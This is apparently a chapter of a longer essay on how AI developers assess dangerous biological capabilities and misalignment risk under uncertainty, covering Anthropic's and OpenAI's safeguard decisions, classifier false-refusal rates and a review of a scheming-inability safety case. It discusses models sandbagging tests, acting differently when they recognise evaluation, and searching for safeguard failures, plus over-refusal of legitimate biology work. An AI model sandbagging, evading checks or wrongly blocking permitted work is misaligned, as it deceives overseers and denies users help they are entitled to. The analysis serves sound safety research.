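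The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on the two virology tasks, so one score was high enough to rule the danger in and the other fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It scored above the experts' average on a virology test with images, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 fell between the thresholds on both virology tasks. If one failure to rule out the danger had been enough, all three models would have needed ASL-3. Anthropic instead used its judgement to weigh the tests together.

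No theorem limits how often that judgement is wrong. The trial measured written plans, and Anthropic was unsure how improvements in those plans would translate into real attacks. The limits of 2.8 and 5 came from the company's own threat analysis, since there is no record of such attacks to calibrate them against. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, questioned whether companies' tests measure the risk of amateurs developing bioweapons at all. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about this catastrophic risk, so the company judges its safeguards by a largely qualitative standard.

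The rule is conservative because it requires more protection when the developer is in doubt, but it isn't a guaranteed-conservative method. If every test misses the same dangerous skill, the developer will have no doubt and will wrongly approve the model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company wasn't certain its new model posed severe bioweapon risks, but hadn't ruled them out either. That describes the evidence accurately, and a stronger claim in either direction would have needed better tests.

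### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but classified it as High as a precaution. It gave the same reason for classifying gpt-5-thinking, one of its GPT-5 models, as High.

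The classification activated extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent refuses prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and that other systems flag suspicious requests for experts to review. One OpenAI employee said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

"No definitive evidence" is a weak basis for action because it is also true of every harmless model, so the decision must have depended on how close to the threshold OpenAI thought the model was. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the High classification. Unless the agent's tools made the difference, either o3 should have had the safeguards too, or OpenAI had become more cautious since then. Both explanations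 are possible because the rule sets no fixed margin below the threshold.

### What the safeguards cost

The ASL-3 protections are meant to prevent misuse and theft of the model. To prevent misuse, Anthropic runs *classifiers*, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous biological information. It also pays outside researchers to find ways around the classifiers, and exempts some vetted organisations whose legitimate work would otherwise be blocked. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against theft, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's secure systems and requiring two people to approve sensitive access.

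The classifiers inevitably block some harmless requests. An early version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000. That is about 19 extra refusals, and an exact confidence interval for such a count runs from 0.23% to 0.59%. This version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% of real traffic, and their final system used a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate version.

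The rate of one refusal in 2,000 (0.05%) is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. In one of Anthropic's experiments, classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9% of the questions in an advanced biology set. After Anthropic retrained them to stop newly discovered attacks, they blocked 21.5%. The 0.05% rate came from different classifiers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that biologists get most of the wrongful refusals, just as a few categories of image can have very low coverage when average coverage looks fine.

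The burden of conservative safeguards rose again with more capable models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. They flagged some harmless requests and were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes cybersecurity as well as biology. The system passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, which makes each false alarm less disruptive.

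*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% two months later. It still blocked work that could be used for both good and harm, such as virology and toxicology. If the removed blocks were all unnecessary, at least that share of the original blocks were false alarms. Starting with a wide margin and narrowing it as false alarms accumulate is a sensible way to calibrate a safeguard. But users usually complain about false alarms, and a missed attack may leave no trace, so a company that learns mainly from complaints will tend to loosen its safeguards too far.

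### From ruling out to estimating

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. It puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models.

The newer system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it applies the safeguards to them without further debate.

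In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it were over the relevant threshold because it was unsure whether it was. Anthropic no longer treats doubt this way at the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Under the 2025 approach, Mythos 5 might well have counted as a CB-2 model.

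The safeguards for CB-1 reduce the harm such a mistake could do. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic offers the general public only Fable, the version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. With the 5.2 release in November 2026, Anthropic let organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. But Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so limiting the harm depends heavily on the safeguards and the vetting.

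For many models, Anthropic argues for safety by comparison with another model. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 couldn't automate AI research to a dangerous degree because it was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test. It also judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argues that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such comparisons as a common way to argue for safety when there is no ground truth to test against.

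The argument about Sonnet 5 is sound if the tests cover the relevant skills and Mythos 5 was below the threshold. But if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it also misjudged the models it compared with Mythos 5. Small differences also add up over many releases, as in Hamm and Zhang's self-improving systems, so comparing each model with a fixed reference is safer than comparing it with its predecessor. Anthropic does this to some extent when it asks whether a model could substitute for its researchers, or whether AI has doubled the pace of its development.

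Google DeepMind's framework builds in a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. This assumption relies on a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow, so the margin may be too small if they grow faster than forecast.

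### Estimates in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the models' actual training, and direct tests of their behavior. On their own, these arguments support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

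Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 20%, and each of four observations is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the observations are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models don't behave differently when they recognise a test, they may provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance falls to 7.7%. Anthropic lists this concern among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

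Anthropic has already revised one of these estimates. In July 2026, it rated the overall alignment risk as "very low", but by September it had raised the rating to "low" after incidents with its models. This suggests that the earlier estimate was somewhat over-confident, and Anthropic deserves credit for revising it. But because "very low" had no number attached, nobody can calculate how far off it was. Anthropic's forecast of ability was more accurate. Mythos 5's skill at AI research followed the trend Anthropic expected, and tests by the independent evaluator METR were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below the company's human engineers.

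Catastrophes are too rare to calibrate the estimates. If releases were independent and equally risky, even 20 without a catastrophe would give a 95% upper bound of 14% on the chance of a catastrophe per release. Companies could learn more by making numerical forecasts of common events, such as how many serious incidents a model will cause in its first three months, and publishing the results. They could also forecast rare harmful answers using the tail extrapolations described earlier, though these have large errors.

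Outsiders can also check the judgements, but this is slow. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out how much the decision depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the next system card, from November, in which Anthropic presented alignment risk as a change from its previous assessment. Because developers release a new model every month or two, they have a strong incentive to report only what changed.

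### What behavioral tests can support

Some AI developers also write safety cases, as Waymo does for its cars. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined one that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, in two steps:

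1. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The second step has a safety margin, because its conclusion holds even if the company is wrong about one of the two abilities. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But both could be wrong together if the model deliberately did badly on tests, and the reviewers found no proof that Gemini hadn't done so.

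They concluded that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model performed on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claims that matter in deployment, that the model lacks these abilities in real use. They also argued that behavioral tests of a black-box model can't, on their own, justify a decision where an error could be very harmful. This is the same problem as having a valid confidence bound on the wrong quantity, since more test runs would make the narrow claims more certain without making the broader ones much stronger.

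The reviewers also challenged the first step. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, though nobody was hiding anything. The incident shows that severe harm can get past ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth, although it was an accident and did not involve a scheming AI.

The review itself is limited because the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, had little contact with Google, and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case for a real decision. They based their statement about what behavioral tests can justify on experience in other safety-critical industries, not on measured error rates for AI. Even so, six people working about one day a week for three months found serious gaps, which is a good reason to make such reviews routine. Such reviews still seem rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI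 Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for independent verification of their main claims and found none. With such a small sample, the upper confidence limit on the share of papers with independent verification is 27.8% by the Wilson method and 30.8% by the exact method.

### Do capable systems seek out the worst case?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a more radical objection to evidence from tests: a capable AI system is a powerful optimizer, and if its goals conflict with people's, it will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. Random test inputs don't reflect this search, so good average performance on them doesn't show that the system is safe.

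The arithmetic supports part of this. If a safeguard fails on one input in a million, a single random request is very unlikely to get through, but someone who can try three million different inputs has a 95% chance of finding a failure. Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions and the reworded requests to Phi-4 showed the same effect.

In those cases, people did the searching. For a model to do it, the model must have goals that conflict with its developers' and must expect an edge case to serve them. Yao's argument assumes the conflict, so it can't show how likely the conflict is. If $q$ is the chance that a model is misaligned in this way, $s$ is the chance that such a model finds a failure, and $\epsilon$ is the failure rate on ordinary inputs, the risk is roughly

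$$qs + (1-q)\epsilon.$$

With $q$ = 1%, $s$ = 95% and $\epsilon$ = one in a million, the risk is about 0.95%, nearly all of it from misalignment. Yao is therefore right that a low average failure rate can be almost irrelevant. But developers can reduce the risk by lowering $q$ or $s$, and they need evidence about both. They can search for failures, as Anthropic does when it pays people to attack its safeguards, but this helps less if the model can search better than its testers.

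Yao also offers a series of theorems to show that safe AI is practically impossible, but these are much less convincing. One states that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen system has no chance of being safe. The proof sketch shows that the boundary between safe and unsafe systems is infinitely thin, which doesn't mean the safe region is. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety limit, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none.

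Another theorem states that checking a system's safety is intractable in the worst case, but particular systems can still be checked, as when verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties. Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe system would pass them all, but the proof doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a system.

Yao's numerical standard also has a problem. Yao requires an error rate of at most one in a billion, then calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still cause a catastrophe every 11.6 days. The standard would be far too lax if every error were a catastrophe, and needlessly strict if almost none were. Navaie, who also wants safety research to focus on worst cases, treats the aviation industry's one-in-a-billion target only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident data, no well-defined list of failures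 and no stable conditions of use.

### Ranking options without a limit on the worst case

A developer who judges options by their worst case still needs some limit on how bad each option could be. The table below gives a hypothetical comparison of three choices for a new model.

| Choice | Worst outcome | Estimated chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |
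| Release with safeguards | Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 |
| Don't release | Catastrophe | 1 in 20,000 |

Withholding the model doesn't bring the risk to zero, because an attacker could use another company's model, or the withheld model might have helped stop an attack. All three choices therefore have the same worst outcome, and a rule based only on the worst outcome gives no reason to prefer one over another.

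A developer can compare the options by estimating the chance of catastrophe under each. If safeguards reduce that chance by 9 in 10,000, they are worthwhile unless their drawbacks are worse than 9/10,000 of the harm of a catastrophe. If withholding the model reduces the chance by a further 1 in 20,000, that might or might not justify losing the model's benefits. The estimates may be badly wrong, but a developer who refuses to make any has no basis for preferring safeguards. A developer who treats a catastrophe as infinitely bad must always choose the option with the lowest probability of one, even if the difference is tiny and the lost benefits are large.

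Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the failure probability of a general-purpose system, and proposes requiring more evidence when the possible harm is more severe and irreversible. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify when the evidence is sufficient. The rule-out approach of 2025 was more practical because the developer applied worst-case reasoning only to the narrow question of whether the model had a particular capability, and then compared two definite actions whose downsides could be estimated.
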